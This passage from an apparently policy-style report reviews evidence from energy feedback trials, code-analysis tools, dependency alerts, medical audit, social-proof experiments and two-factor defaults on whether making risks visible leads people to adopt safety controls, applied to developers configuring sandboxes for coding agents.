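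A large effect is therefore possible without volunteers or a financial motive. The guests may have cared about the environment, or the display may have made them feel that the hotel was watching. Showing the temperature in the other rooms made the second explanation less likely but did not rule it out. Two of the researchers owned shares in the company that makes the meter, though neither helped analyze the data.

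Hotel guests saved 0.215 kilowatt-hours per shower, less than half of what home users had saved in their first three showers with feedback. Hotel showers used less energy to begin with, which left less to cut, and the pattern among light and heavy users at home suggests that this alone could explain the gap. The smaller saving therefore need not mean that the guests, who were unpaid and uninformed, cared less.

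Hotel guests who saw only the temperature used 28% less energy per shower than the control group at home. The researchers attribute this largely to lower water flow, probably from water-saving showerheads. If they are right, a fitting that guests had not chosen saved about three times as much energy as the display. The comparison is not randomised, and hotel guests may differ from people at home in other ways, but it suggests that making energy use visible can work well and still save less than changing the equipment.

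Tiefenbeck and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in feedback over rules such as a ban on high-flow showerheads. A ban affects everyone regardless of how much they would mind the change, whereas feedback lets people decide how to respond. In their trial, the 20% of participants with the strongest environmental attitudes saved 0.75 kilowatt-hours per shower, compared with 0.5 for the 20% with the weakest. Participants also preferred shorter showers to reduced flow. These results support letting people choose how much to save and how, but they don't show that feedback would save more than a ban.

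### Why better-designed studies find smaller savings

Early studies of energy feedback, mostly with small groups of volunteers, reported savings of 5 to 15%. Later trials of household displays and websites usually found 1 to 5%, and the quality of the research explains much of the difference. Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio's 2013 meta-analysis of 156 field trials, which covered several ways of encouraging people to save energy, found savings of 2.0% in studies with adequate controls and 9.6% in those without. McKerracher and Torriti's 2013 meta-analysis of 33 trials of in-home displays found savings of 2.6% in the best studies and 8.2% in small studies whose researchers were closely involved with volunteers.

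People may use less energy simply because they know they are being studied, which is one way that trials can exaggerate the savings from displays. Kelly and Knottenbelt describe an experiment in which half of 6,350 participants received weekly postcards saying that they were part of a study of electricity use and did not need to do anything. This half reduced their consumption by 2.7%. That is about as large as the effect of displays in the best trials, so comparing households that have a display with households nobody has contacted could show a similar saving even if the display did nothing.

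Relying on volunteers can also make studies overstate savings. Kelly and Knottenbelt reviewed 12 studies of feedback that breaks electricity use down by appliance or activity. The average saving was 4.5%, but participants in all 12 had chosen to take part. In the three studies that reported it, an average of 16% of the people approached agreed to join. If only people like these saved energy, the average saving across the population would be 16% of 4.5%, or about 0.7%. Kelly and Knottenbelt acknowledge that this calculation is crude, since some people who would not join a study might still save a little.

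Selective reporting can exaggerate the results further. Researchers are less likely to write up a trial that finds no effect, and companies that sell feedback have little reason to publicise one. Some researchers may also try several statistical methods and report the one that gives a significant result.

Great Britain's replacement of traditional gas and electricity meters with smart ones provides evidence on a much larger scale. Energy suppliers offer an in-home display to every household that gets a smart meter. *Reviewing energy supplier evidence on impacts of smart metering* (Chan, Hardy and colleagues, 2023), written for the government, combined seven studies from four suppliers. *Monitoring smart meter energy savings using the National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework* (Gornall and Mancey, 2024), a separate official analysis, covered meters that suppliers installed between 2015 and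 2018. It grouped homes by supplier and year of installation, and compared each group's change in consumption with that of similar homes that still had traditional meters.

| Estimate of first-year savings | Electricity | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Government forecast of 2019 | 3.0% | 2.2% (0.5% for prepaying customers) |
| Chan and colleagues, all seven studies counted separately | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Chan and colleagues, one supplier's four studies counted as one | 2.6% | 2.4% |
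| Gornall and Mancey, median across groups | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The higher estimate by Chan and colleagues depends heavily on one supplier, whose four studies found electricity savings of 3.7 to 4.4%. The other three suppliers found savings of 1.1 to 1.9%. Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the first supplier had provided better displays and advice, or had different customers or methods of analysis.

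None of these estimates isolates the effect of the display. Households with smart meters also received more accurate bills and advice on saving energy, and a national campaign encouraged them to use less. The studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed also covered customers who had chosen to get a smart meter. Researchers can match such customers to others with similar homes and past consumption, but they rarely know people's attitudes. Someone who asks for a smart meter because she has decided to save energy would probably have used less anyway.

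The next official evaluation may not resolve this. The evaluation's final analysis is expected at the end of 2026, according to DESNZ's *Smart metering roll-out* (2026), a plan from the UK's energy department. The evaluation relies mainly on surveys and interviews, partly because a representative comparison group is hard to find now that over two-thirds of eligible meters in Great Britain are smart.

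Part of the gap between household displays and shower meters must come from the kind of feedback they give, because poor research methods cannot explain all of it. The hotel experiment had a randomised control group and no volunteers, and it still found a large effect. A display that shows a household's total consumption leaves people to work out which action is responsible, and most of that total may come from appliances running in the background, such as the fridge.

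### What happens after months

The evidence on whether savings last is mixed. Houde, Todd and colleagues found in *Real-time Feedback and Electricity Consumption* that access to real-time feedback cut household electricity use by an average of 5.7%, with significant reductions for up to four weeks. In the Swiss households, the effect of the shower meter did not fade over two months. The meter switched itself on whenever the water ran, so people did not have to remember to look at it. It also stayed in place throughout, so the stable effect doesn't show that people would have kept up the habit without it.

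The British figures cover a longer period. Gornall and Mancey found that electricity savings in the third year after installation ranged from 2.4 to 2.9%, close to or above the typical saving in the first year. Gas savings lasted in most groups but declined in some. Savings may have lasted because households kept paying attention to the display, because they kept receiving accurate bills, or because some made a single lasting change, such as resetting the heating timer.

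Jessoe and Rapson's experiment offers some evidence on how habits form. Over the two months, both groups that faced price rises gradually used less electricity on ordinary days as well. Between 7 and 8 in the evening, use fell by 24% among households without a display and 21% among those with one, so the repeated price rises apparently created the habit and the display added little to it. The display mainly affected how households responded on the day of a price rise. When the rise came with a day's notice, households with a display used about 10% less in the two hours before and after it, while those without one showed no significant change.

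Whether people keep checking their energy use depends partly on where it is displayed. Kelly and Knottenbelt describe two field trials in which an in-home display of total consumption did better than a website that broke consumption down by appliance. In one trial, participants looked at the display eight times a day on average and at the website only once. In the other, some participants did not trust the website's estimates for individual appliances. The trials suggest that detail cannot make up for information being out of sight, but they do not show that detail is useless, because the two groups used different devices.

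A Swedish website shows the problem more clearly. In a study of about 2,000 households, only 32% of those with access ever visited it. Visitors cut their electricity use by an average of 15%, and the savings lasted for the four years of the study, while the others saved nothing. The average saving across everyone with access was therefore about 5%. Even this may overstate the website's effect, because some visitors may have already decided to save energy and used the site to check their progress.

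### From energy use to safety controls

The trials suggest that feedback works best when it arrives during an action, concerns only that action and takes no effort to see. None of these conditions seems to be necessary. The Connecticut displays showed only the consumption of the whole house, yet households that had them responded more strongly to prices, perhaps because people could experiment with one appliance at a time. It also helps if users bear the cost, though the hotel guests evidently had some other motive.

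A coding agent's closest equivalent to the shower meter would be a live display of the files it is reading and the commands it is running, next to the controls that restrict them. A weekly summary would be more like home energy reports, the periodic mailings that compare a household's consumption with its neighbours' and typically save about 2% of electricity.

The comparison has limits, because energy use is continuous and its cost is certain. Every extra minute in the shower uses more energy, and someone who turns off the tap sees the reading on the display stop rising. A developer who turns on a sandbox usually sees no benefit, since on most days nothing would have gone wrong without it. A display can show what the agent does, but it can rarely show the harm that a control has prevented. It might even reduce caution, because harm is rare and a long record of uneventful sessions could convince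 the developer that she does not need the control.

Visible feedback can change behavior even when the stakes are small. People responded to the shower display although the average saving at home was worth only about 0.11 francs per shower, at the energy and water prices the Swiss researchers assumed. The cost was visible and easy to reduce. A developer may therefore respond to a small risk if she can see it and easily reduce it. The daily messages about app permissions worked partly in this way, by giving exact counts and a direct route to the settings.

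The idea of slack may also apply to agents. An agent may have access to folders and credentials that it never uses, and a developer could lose almost nothing by withdrawing this access if a display showed it was unused. The largest gains might come from developers who had granted the most access, just as the heaviest users of hot water saved the most. But much of the risk developers take is not slack. Someone who runs an agent in bypass mode gets her work done faster, and may decide that the time saved is worth the risk even when she can see everything the agent does.

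The energy trials also measured a different outcome from the adoption of a safety control, because they recorded how much people consumed, which depends on decisions made every day. The nearest equivalent to a sandbox would be a water-saving showerhead, which keeps working once installed, and the shower trials did not test whether feedback led people to buy one. A display has to work on a developer only once, and the shower meter did have its full effect the first time people saw the feedback. But they only had to turn off the water a little sooner, whereas configuring a sandbox can take hours.

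## Dashboards and performance reports at work

Fixing a fault in a program, like configuring a sandbox, takes time, interrupts other work and usually brings no visible reward. Software companies have tried several ways of showing engineers the faults in their code. The results are a better guide to whether people will do laborious work because they have seen a problem than results from energy displays, which can prompt easier actions such as turning off a shower.

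Dashboards and performance reports depend on telemetry, the data that software or a device automatically records about its own operation or use. Telemetry can be collected without anyone looking at it. For example, a coding agent may save a full trace, a record of its steps and stated reasons, that the developer never opens. A dashboard makes the record easier to read, but someone still has to open the dashboard and act on what it shows.

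### The same analysis in a list and in code review

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how Facebook introduced Infer, a program that searches code for faults without running it. At first, Infer checked the company's whole Android codebase every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers acted on almost none, although the team believed that fewer than a fifth of the reports were false alarms.

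The team then ran Infer each time a developer submitted a change for code review, when colleagues check new code before it joins the main codebase. Infer's findings appeared as comments in the tool that human reviewers used. Developers now fixed over 70% of the reported problems, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A developer who receives a report about old code has to stop working on her current problem and recall an old one, whereas during code review she is already thinking about the code in question. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old fault, because whoever wrote the code may have left the company, while the right person for a fault in a new change is almost always the one submitting it. The team also aimed to deliver results within 15 to 20 minutes, because after an hour the developer might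 have moved on to another problem.

The comparison was not an experiment, and more than the timing changed. In code review, Infer normally reported only faults introduced by the new change, while the nightly list covered code that might have run for years without visible problems. Reviewers could also see the comments, which probably made them harder to ignore. Even 20 to 30 reports are enough to rule out chance as the cause of so large a gap, but this comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of the other differences.

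Google's experience suggests that interruption was only part of the problem. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that the company set up a dashboard of faults in its Java code in 2006, but few engineers visited it. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers set aside a week to work through the warnings, yet they fixed only 640 of the 3,954 they reviewed, or 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but concerned faults too minor to be worth fixing.

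Late reports may therefore fail partly because developers have already fixed the serious faults. In a later survey, Google's developers judged that 74% of the problems they saw while compiling new code were real, compared with 21% of those in code that had already passed review. Testing and use had presumably exposed most of the real problems in the reviewed code.

Google now shows many findings from its code-analysis tools during code review, through a system called Tricorder, and many come with a correction that the developer can apply with a click. Each day in January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and authors applied about 3,000 automatic corrections. Managers do not generally require engineers to use these tools, but reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, which is close to a requirement.

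For some faults, Google went further and stopped the code from compiling. Its engineers ignored warnings from the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so the compiler team turned new checks into errors. It first corrected every existing instance so that the new errors wouldn't break anyone's work. A similar team working on Java sent proposed corrections to the developers responsible, and only 2% of those surveyed reacted negatively. Some groups have since asked for checks that block their own changes.

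These errors are narrow mandates, as this report uses the term, and they worked where a visible warning had failed. They were acceptable partly because Google used them only for checks with almost no false alarms and an easy fix. Those conditions would be hard to meet for a coding agent's commands, because many are dangerous in one project and routine in another.

Dashboards work for people whose job is to read them, but an individual developer has no security engineer to do this for her. Facebook's security engineers use a dashboard to sort through reports from Zoncolan, a program that looks for security and privacy faults. In six months, checks of the whole codebase, which feed this dashboard, led to the discovery of 122 severe problems, and checks during code review prevented another 211. According to Distefano and colleagues, about 80% of Zoncolan's reports from both kinds of check led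 to action.

### Dependency alerts and ready-made fixes

Alerts about dependencies, the packages of other people's code that a program relies on, do reach developers who work alone. When someone discovers a security flaw in a package, every project that uses it needs a newer version. *Securing Dependencies*, by Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, cites an earlier study in which 69% of developers whose projects had vulnerable dependencies were unaware of them. This finding supports premise 1.

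GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, has a tool called Dependabot that can send a project's maintainer an alert describing a flaw. The maintainer then has to work out the fix. Dependabot can also open a pull request, a proposed change that contains the fix and that the maintainer can merge into the project with a click.

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) comes closest to comparing the two approaches. It covers 7,470 JavaScript projects. Some displayed a badge that turned red when dependencies were out of date, and others received pull requests from a tool called Greenkeeper. Projects with the badge upgraded 1.4 times as often as projects with neither, and those with pull requests 1.6 times as often. The average delay between updates was 113 days with the badge, 85 with pull requests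 and 114 with neither.

The badge was thus associated with more upgrades but hardly any faster ones, while pull requests were associated with more and faster upgrades. Since the projects chose their own tools, some of the difference may reflect how carefully their maintainers already worked. Projects that used pull requests also had to return to an older version more often, typically after two or three days. In a small survey, 54% of developers said they would rather have a passive display such as a badge or dashboard than an automated mechanism, so developers' stated preferences are evidently a poor guide to which tool will get them to act fastest.

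Studies of Dependabot find that maintainers accept many of its security fixes, though estimates vary. He, He and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, found that maintainers merged about three-quarters of them. Half of these merges happened within about four hours if the project had configured Dependabot's routine updates, and within 18 hours otherwise. But the study included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot requests, so it left out those that ignored Dependabot from the start. Mohayeji and colleagues found that maintainers of 978 JavaScript projects merged 57% of 4,195 security requests.

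The merge rate understates how often maintainers removed the flaw. In the same 978 projects, maintainers removed about 85% of the vulnerabilities, 64% of them with Dependabot's fix and the rest by hand. Manual fixes could take months. In some manual fixes, the maintainer chose the version Dependabot had proposed even though a newer one existed, which suggests the rejected request still informed the decision. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many flaws maintainers would have removed without Dependabot.

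Routine updates can protect a project from flaws its maintainers don't know about. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, identified projects that had installed the corrected version of a package before the flaw became public. It also found that maintainers adopted routine updates much sooner when a bot had proposed them.

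Since July 2025, maintainers have been able to turn on a lasting control in Dependabot that makes it wait a few days before proposing a new version of a package. Attackers sometimes publish a malicious version of a trusted package, and a tool that updates promptly will then propose it to everyone. The delay gives others time to discover the attack. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects, or 9%, turned on the delay in its first ten months. Of the 92 whose reasons were known, 43 did so after a warning from a program that checks configuration files.

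None of the 135 projects had given up the delay by the end of the study, although a few removed it temporarily because of technical problems. This fits the idea that one warning can be enough for a control that needs no further attention, but it is weak evidence that the effect lasts, because adoption was fastest in the final two months. The study also does not show how many projects received the same warning and did nothing. Organisations owned 88% of the projects that adopted the delay and 69% of the others, so people working alone may respond less. GitHub later made a three-day delay the default, which brought it to projects whose maintainers had never considered it.

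### Audit and feedback in medicine

Medicine has much stronger evidence, because researchers have repeatedly tested performance reports in randomised trials. In this method, called audit and feedback, someone measures a health professional's work against a standard or target and gives them the result. Unlike a dashboard, the report usually goes directly to the professional, so these trials mostly test whether people act on a record once they have it. The latest review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found 292 randomised studies.

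That review, *Audit and feedback* (2025), compared feedback with a control group on 558 yes-or-no measures of professional practice, such as whether a patient received a recommended treatment, from 177 of the studies. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, which would raise the number of eligible patients receiving a treatment from 60 in every 100 to about 63. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed gains of at least 8.6 points. The mean was higher, at 6.2 points, probably because some large gains pulled it up and the calculation gave more weight to larger trials.

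These modest figures may still overstate the effect of feedback alone, because more than half of the groups that received it also received education, and 15% received reminders. Earlier Cochrane reviews found larger median gains. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives the 2003 figure as 7 points, and a later review of 140 trials found 4.3 points. The gains may have shrunk because later trials started from better care or compared feedback with stronger alternatives, rather than because feedback became less effective.

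The wide spread suggests that the design of the feedback matters. OHRI, an Ottawa research institute whose members contributed to the latest review, reports that feedback works better when it gives individuals their own figures, covers work with plenty of room for improvement, comes in several formats, involves respected colleagues and uses top performers as the benchmark. According to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, effects in the earlier collection were also larger when people received feedback more than once and when it included explicit targets and an action plan.

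Most of these patterns come from comparing trials that also differ in other ways. A hospital that provides an action plan, for example, may do better because it is better organised. But the finding that plans help fits the evidence from software, where developers responded more when a remedy came with the problem. The finding that feedback works better where there is more room for improvement fits the shower trials, in which the heaviest users saved the most.

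### Feedback from a driver's phone

In car insurance, telemetry can affect people who never look at it. Most of the ten largest American car insurers offer policies that track driving through a phone app or a device in the car and set the price accordingly. A driver may learn that her premium has risen without learning which habit raised it.

*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 2,020 customers who agreed to take part. At the start, the median driver handled a phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving. Customers who received both money for improving and feedback comparing them with other drivers handled their phones 15 to 21% less than the control group. For the median driver, that would be roughly 32 to 45 fewer seconds per hour.

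This improvement is useful because looking away from the road for more than two seconds sharply raises the risk of a crash. But these drivers had a financial reason to change, so the trial does not show what the feedback would have done without the money. Like the Connecticut electricity trial, it supports combining information with a consequence that people care about, which an agent dashboard would not provide by itself.

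### Gaming, resistance and overload

People who know they are being measured may improve the figure and neglect its purpose. One developer surveyed by Mirhosseini and Parnin complained that update tools make less experienced engineers feel compelled to "keep things green". This can be dangerous because a new release may be malicious, a risk that the delay in Dependabot reduces. In March 2026, attackers used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. A maintainer who installed every update immediately to keep a badge green would have been more exposed than one who waited.

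The trials have a milder form of the same weakness. Most of the medical results measure what professionals did and give little evidence of whether patients became healthier. In the driving trial, a driver who put her phone in a holder and kept reading it might improve her score without watching the road any more closely. The best remedy is to check the measure against independent evidence of harm. Facebook did this with Zoncolan by looking at severe faults found in other ways, such as reports from outside researchers, and counted about 11 that Zoncolan should have caught. A coding agent's dashboard would need a similar check, because a fall in blocked commands could mean that the agent had become safer or that the developer had loosened the rules.

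Monitoring can also provoke resistance. Several developers told Mirhosseini and Parnin that they wanted to decide for themselves when to update, and one objected to badge counts that "nag". These developers resented the tool more than being watched by an employer. The code-analysis cases and the driving trial also provide little evidence about workers who are monitored against their will. The drivers had all agreed to take part, so those who most disliked being tracked probably did not volunteer.

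Google let engineers object through a button in Tricorder marked "Not useful". If complaints about one of Tricorder's analysers pass 10%, the team switches it off until someone improves it. Engineers pressed the button about 250 times a day, compared with 5,000 daily requests for a fix. A developer who works alone has less reason to resist a record of her agent's actions, since it is for her own use. That could change if she thought the agent's vendor would also use it to judge her.

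Overload is the best documented of the three problems. Engineers at Facebook could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting and might overlook an important one, according to the company's *Fix Fast* (2021). A study by He and colleagues found that projects often began with frequent Dependabot updates and later cut back. When projects changed the limit on open requests more than 90 days after adopting the tool, 62.5% of the changes lowered it. Of the 1,823 projects, 11.3% abandoned Dependabot's routine updates. Only 27 of those gave reasons, and the most common was the number of notifications. Habituation to frequent notifications probably makes overload worse.

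More than two-thirds of the projects that left Dependabot still wanted automatic updates and switched to another bot or built their own automation. In the accompanying survey, 47% of developers disagreed that Dependabot opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 31% agreed. The burden depends heavily on how many dependencies a project has and how often they change.

Tool makers can reduce the number of alerts by grouping related updates, reporting only new problems or filtering out those that are unlikely to matter. *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025) notes that GitHub expected one such filter to remove about 15% of alerts for JavaScript packages. But stricter filters usually hide some real dangers too. Facebook deals with this by sending Zoncolan's less certain findings to security engineers and showing other developers only the clearest ones. Someone working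 alone has nobody else to review the alerts that a filter removes.

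## Seeing whether other people use a control

A developer who works alone may still turn on a sandbox because she knows that developers she respects use one. Unlike disclosures, displays and dashboards, this kind of visibility shows how other people behave and may reveal nothing about what the system does. It could therefore raise adoption without correcting anyone's beliefs about the danger, so it does not depend on premise 1 or 2.

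### Why visible practices spread

The idea comes from research on how new practices spread. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003) names five perceived qualities of a practice that speed or slow its adoption: its advantage over what it replaces, its fit with people's values and habits, its complexity, how easily people can try it on a small scale, and its observability, meaning how easily others can see its results. Rogers gives the example of solar water heaters in California, where three or four households on one block often have them while many other blocks have none. He takes this as a sign that people copy what they can see, but neighbours also tend to have similar incomes and houses, so some clustering would occur without any copying. Rogers considers advantage and fit more important than observability.

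Safety controls have low observability because nobody can see the harm they prevent. Rogers (2002) argues in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that practices meant to prevent future harm spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed.

In their 2022 review, Das and colleagues use "observability" in a slightly different sense, to mean people's ability to see and imitate the security behaviour of others. This kind of observability is easier to improve, because a designer can show that someone uses a control even when its benefit is invisible. Most security tools lack it, because they sit in settings menus and change little that another person would notice. One exception is the small hardware key that some people use for two-factor login.

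### Telling Facebook users about their friends

*Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* (Das, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether showing people that their friends used security features would lead them to do the same. The researchers showed each of 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about three optional features. Login Notifications alerted users to suspicious logins, Login Approvals was Facebook's two-factor login, and Trusted Contacts let users name three to five friends who could vouch for them if they lost access to their account. One announcement said only that the features were available, and the other seven also said, in different ways, that friends used them.

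A related Facebook patent, *Systems and methods for increasing security sensitivity based on social influence*, describes versions of such a message that give an exact number of friends, a percentage, a minimum or a vague quantity such as "some". In the experiment, simply giving the number worked best, leading 37% more viewers to explore the features than the announcement that did not mention friends.

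People who saw a social announcement were also more likely to adopt a feature than people who saw the plain version. According to the 2022 review, the difference was present after seven days and after five months, so the social announcements did more than prompt brief curiosity. But among people who explored the features, those who had seen a social announcement were no more likely to adopt one.

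As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people see each version of the announcement. If 500 people explore the features after the plain announcement and a fifth of them adopt one, there are 100 adopters. If 37% more people explore after the social announcement and a fifth of them adopt one, there are 137 adopters. That is 37% more adopters, but fewer than four extra per 1,000 viewers.

Das and colleagues conclude that the social announcements raised awareness of the features, and a follow-up survey supported this. It is less clear whether the announcements also made people more willing to use the features. They may have attracted people with less interest in security, who would normally be less likely to adopt a feature after looking at it. If their friends' example made these people more willing, the two effects could have cancelled out and left the adoption rate unchanged among people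 who looked at the features.

The 37% also comes from the most successful of seven versions. Picking the best of several results tends to overstate an effect, because the best result has usually benefited from some luck. Thousands of people saw each version, so the exaggeration may be small.

Messages that do not mention friends can produce similar gains. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on Facebook's prompts for two-factor login, which averaged 622,419 participants each. Stressing users' responsibility for their own security raised the rate of clicks to turn the feature on by over 30%. Explaining how two-factor login works raised it by nearly 30%, and adding the user's name by 26.5%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 37%, which counts visits to a page about three features instead of clicks to turn on one. Still, they give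 little reason to think that friends' behaviour is uniquely persuasive.

Research on passwords gives mixed results too. In an experiment by Egelman and others, described in the 2022 review, people saw either an ordinary strength meter or a comparison of their password with other users' passwords. Both led to stronger passwords for important accounts, with no significant difference between them. In a later study of 48 students, the social comparison did better than an ordinary meter only when it came with instructions for improving the password. The permission messages and automatic code fixes also worked better when people could see what to do next.

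### When early adopters put others off

In ordinary life, people whose friends use a security feature are sometimes less likely to use it themselves. In a 2015 analysis of about 1.5 million Facebook users, Das and the same co-authors compared adoption of the three features with friends' use of them. Georgia Tech's *Making Cybersecurity Social* reports that people with more friends who used Trusted Contacts were more likely to use it themselves. For Login Notifications and Login Approvals, people with some friends using the feature were less likely to adopt it than people with fewer such friends. The relationship became positive only when a very large number of friends used the feature.

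Das's *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis* suggests that the first people to adopt a security tool tend to be unusually worried about security, and that others may see them as paranoid. Someone who knows of only such users may conclude that the tool is not for people like her. Das cites a workplace study in which employees considered colleagues paranoid for encrypting emails that had no obvious need for it, such as emails about lunch. In his own earlier interviews, security experts were reluctant to give friends advice for fear of seeming "nutty".

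The hypothesis fits the contrast between the features. Using Trusted Contacts means involving friends, which makes it more visible and suggests trust more than suspicion. But the features also differ in other ways. Trusted Contacts helps people who have been locked out, whereas Login Approvals adds a step to logging in. With only three features, the analysis cannot show that visibility made the difference.

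Das acknowledges that nobody has tested his explanation in a randomised experiment, and the pattern could have another cause. People whose friends use two-factor login are more likely to have heard of it already. Those who liked the idea may have adopted it early, so the remaining non-users would mostly be people who had decided against it. Non-users without such friends would include more people who had never heard of the feature and might welcome it. Having friends who use it would then be associated with lower adoption even if nobody thought the early adopters were paranoid.

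In the announcement experiment, telling people about their friends' use raised adoption, which seems to contradict this analysis. The difference may lie in which users people notice. Without an announcement, someone may know only about the friend who talks a lot about security. A count also includes friends who never mention it, and doesn't identify any of them. If this is right, revealing the inconspicuous users might overcome a stigma attached to the conspicuous ones. The experiment is also stronger evidence of cause and effect, because it assigned announcements at random, whereas people choose their friends.

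The number of adopters probably matters as well. In Rogers's account, adoption typically takes off once 10 to 20% of people have adopted a practice and others begin to hear about it from their peers. Two-factor login was still below that range among Google account holders in early 2018. Social influence may therefore do little to increase the use of a control when few people use it, which is when an increase is most needed.

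### Comparing households with their neighbours

Trials of home energy reports, which are mailings that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours', have tested this kind of influence on a much larger scale. Hunt Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) evaluated randomised trials covering about 600,000 American households. The reports reduced energy use by 2.0% on average, with reductions of 6.3% in the heaviest-using tenth of households and 0.3% in the lightest-using tenth. The reports also contained tips, so some of the saving may not have come from the comparison with neighbours.

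The average is similar to the savings from in-home displays in the better trials, but it applies to a broader group. Utilities send the reports without waiting for customers to ask, so the trials are not limited to people who signed up to save energy.

In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (2014), Allcott and Todd Rogers examined how long the savings lasted. Households cut their consumption when an early report arrived and then let it rise again, but these swings became smaller as more reports came. When utilities stopped sending reports after two years, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. At that rate, a 2% saving would still be between 1.0 and 1.5% three years later. This is some of the better evidence for premise 4, although people needed two years of reports before their savings lasted this well.

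Later replications were less favourable. In a 2015 study of 111 trials with 8.6 million households, Allcott found that results from the first ten substantially overstated the reports' effect at the next 101 sites. One reason was that utilities in more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more. Random assignment within each trial could not correct for this, because the bias came from which utilities took part. A similar problem could arise if the first developer communities to publicise their members' safety practices were those that already cared most about safety.

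### Badges and public scores for software

Developers can sometimes see each other's practices through repository badges, small images on a project's page that show, for example, whether its tests pass or its dependencies are up to date. The red dependency badge in Mirhosseini and Parnin's study informed maintainers about their own projects, but anyone who visits the page can also see it, so maintainers may keep it green partly for their reputation.

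A badge can indicate good practice without causing it. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, a 2018 study by Asher Trockman and colleagues, examined nearly 300,000 repositories of JavaScript packages. Badges for test coverage or the state of dependencies were mostly reliable signals, since projects that displayed them tended to have more tests and fresher dependencies. Some practices also improved around the time a badge appeared, but the improvements did not always last. The badge did not necessarily cause them, because a maintainer may tidy up a project and then add a badge to advertise the work.

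Public security scores also show whether others use a control. OpenSSF Scorecard, an open-source tool, rates software projects on practices such as reviewing code before accepting it. A 2022 study by Nusrat Zahan and colleagues found that packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Careful projects may find and report more of their flaws, but a good score is still uncertain evidence of less harm, even when it accurately records which practices a project has adopted.

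Badges and scores reveal little about how a developer runs her coding agent. A sandbox on her laptop, for example, normally leaves no trace in the code she publishes. But other contributors can read a project's shared settings file, which can contain permission rules for an agent. Such files could make it easier to copy both careful settings and broad allow-rules written in a hurry.

### When most people do without the control

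Social influence can spread risky habits as easily as safe ones. Rogers warns against assuming that every innovation that spreads is desirable. Laura Dabbish, a co-author of the Facebook studies, says in a Futurum Careers article that if everyone in a group shares a lot of personal information online, others feel pressure to do the same, and those who take precautions may seem overly cautious.

People who are more careful than average may become less careful when they learn what others do. In a 2007 field experiment in California, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told households how their electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used less than average then used more. Adding a smiling face to show approval of low consumption prevented the increase. Similarly, a developer who reviews every command could start reviewing fewer if she learns that most of her peers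 approve commands without reading them.

People may also follow the majority without asking whether it is right. The 2022 review by Das and colleagues describes two experimental systems that showed users how others had handled website cookies and firewall settings. The displays made decisions easier, but some users accepted the consensus without understanding the reasons for it. Attackers could exploit this by creating or recruiting enough users to make an unsafe setting look like the majority's choice.

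The designer of a message can hide the fact that most of a user's friends don't use a control. If 12 of a user's 300 friends have turned it on, "12 of your friends use this" sounds like a recommendation, while the equally true "4% of your friends use this" sounds like a reason not to bother. Facebook's patent covers both forms, as well as a message inviting people with no such friends to be the first. In the 2014 experiment, the plain number did best, perhaps partly because it left out how many friends did not use the features. People who later learned the full figure might feel misled.

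With coding agents, observability may favour the risky choice, however many developers actually use bypass mode. A developer who works without permission prompts can show others the finished product and how quickly she built it, but she could not show them an accident that a sandbox had prevented. Her peers would see the harm from bypass mode only if something went wrong and she chose to talk about it. By Rogers's reasoning, the practice with visible results should spread faster, even if its users lose more in the long run.

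Advice from experts could avoid this problem, because it does not require the control to be popular already. In a controlled experiment by Krsek and others, which the 2022 review also covers, participants chose stricter Facebook privacy settings more often when the suggestion came from a small group of experts or from the public at large. A vendor could likewise tell developers which settings experienced security engineers use for their own agents, though these would have to be engineers whom developers do not dismiss as paranoid.

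## Requirements and defaults

The strong version of the claim is that mandates do not produce adoption, and premise 5 is that they cannot replace visibility for people whom nobody commands. Two-factor login is a good test of both because several large services encouraged it for years, then either required it or turned it on for users. Those affected included many software developers who worked without an employer or administrator.

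### Two-factor login before and after the change

Google had promoted two-factor login for several years, according to Fortune (2021), yet fewer than 10% of its account holders had enrolled by early 2018. In 2021, it started turning the feature on automatically. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google enrolled over 150 million people this way and required over 2 million YouTube creators to enrol. Enrolment was a default for the 150 million, who could turn the feature off again, but a mandate for the creators. Kim does not say how many people turned it off, so the figure shows the default's reach but not how many people kept the control.

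Kim also reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among these users, which seems to be a comparison with their own past. 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing them with people who had not enrolled. That comparison would be weaker, because Google had said it would begin with accounts that were suitably set up, and their owners may already have been harder to hack. Enrollment probably caused some of the decrease, since a thief with only the password can no longer log in. But the 50% combines users enrolled by default with those required to enroll, so it cannot show which approach protected people better.

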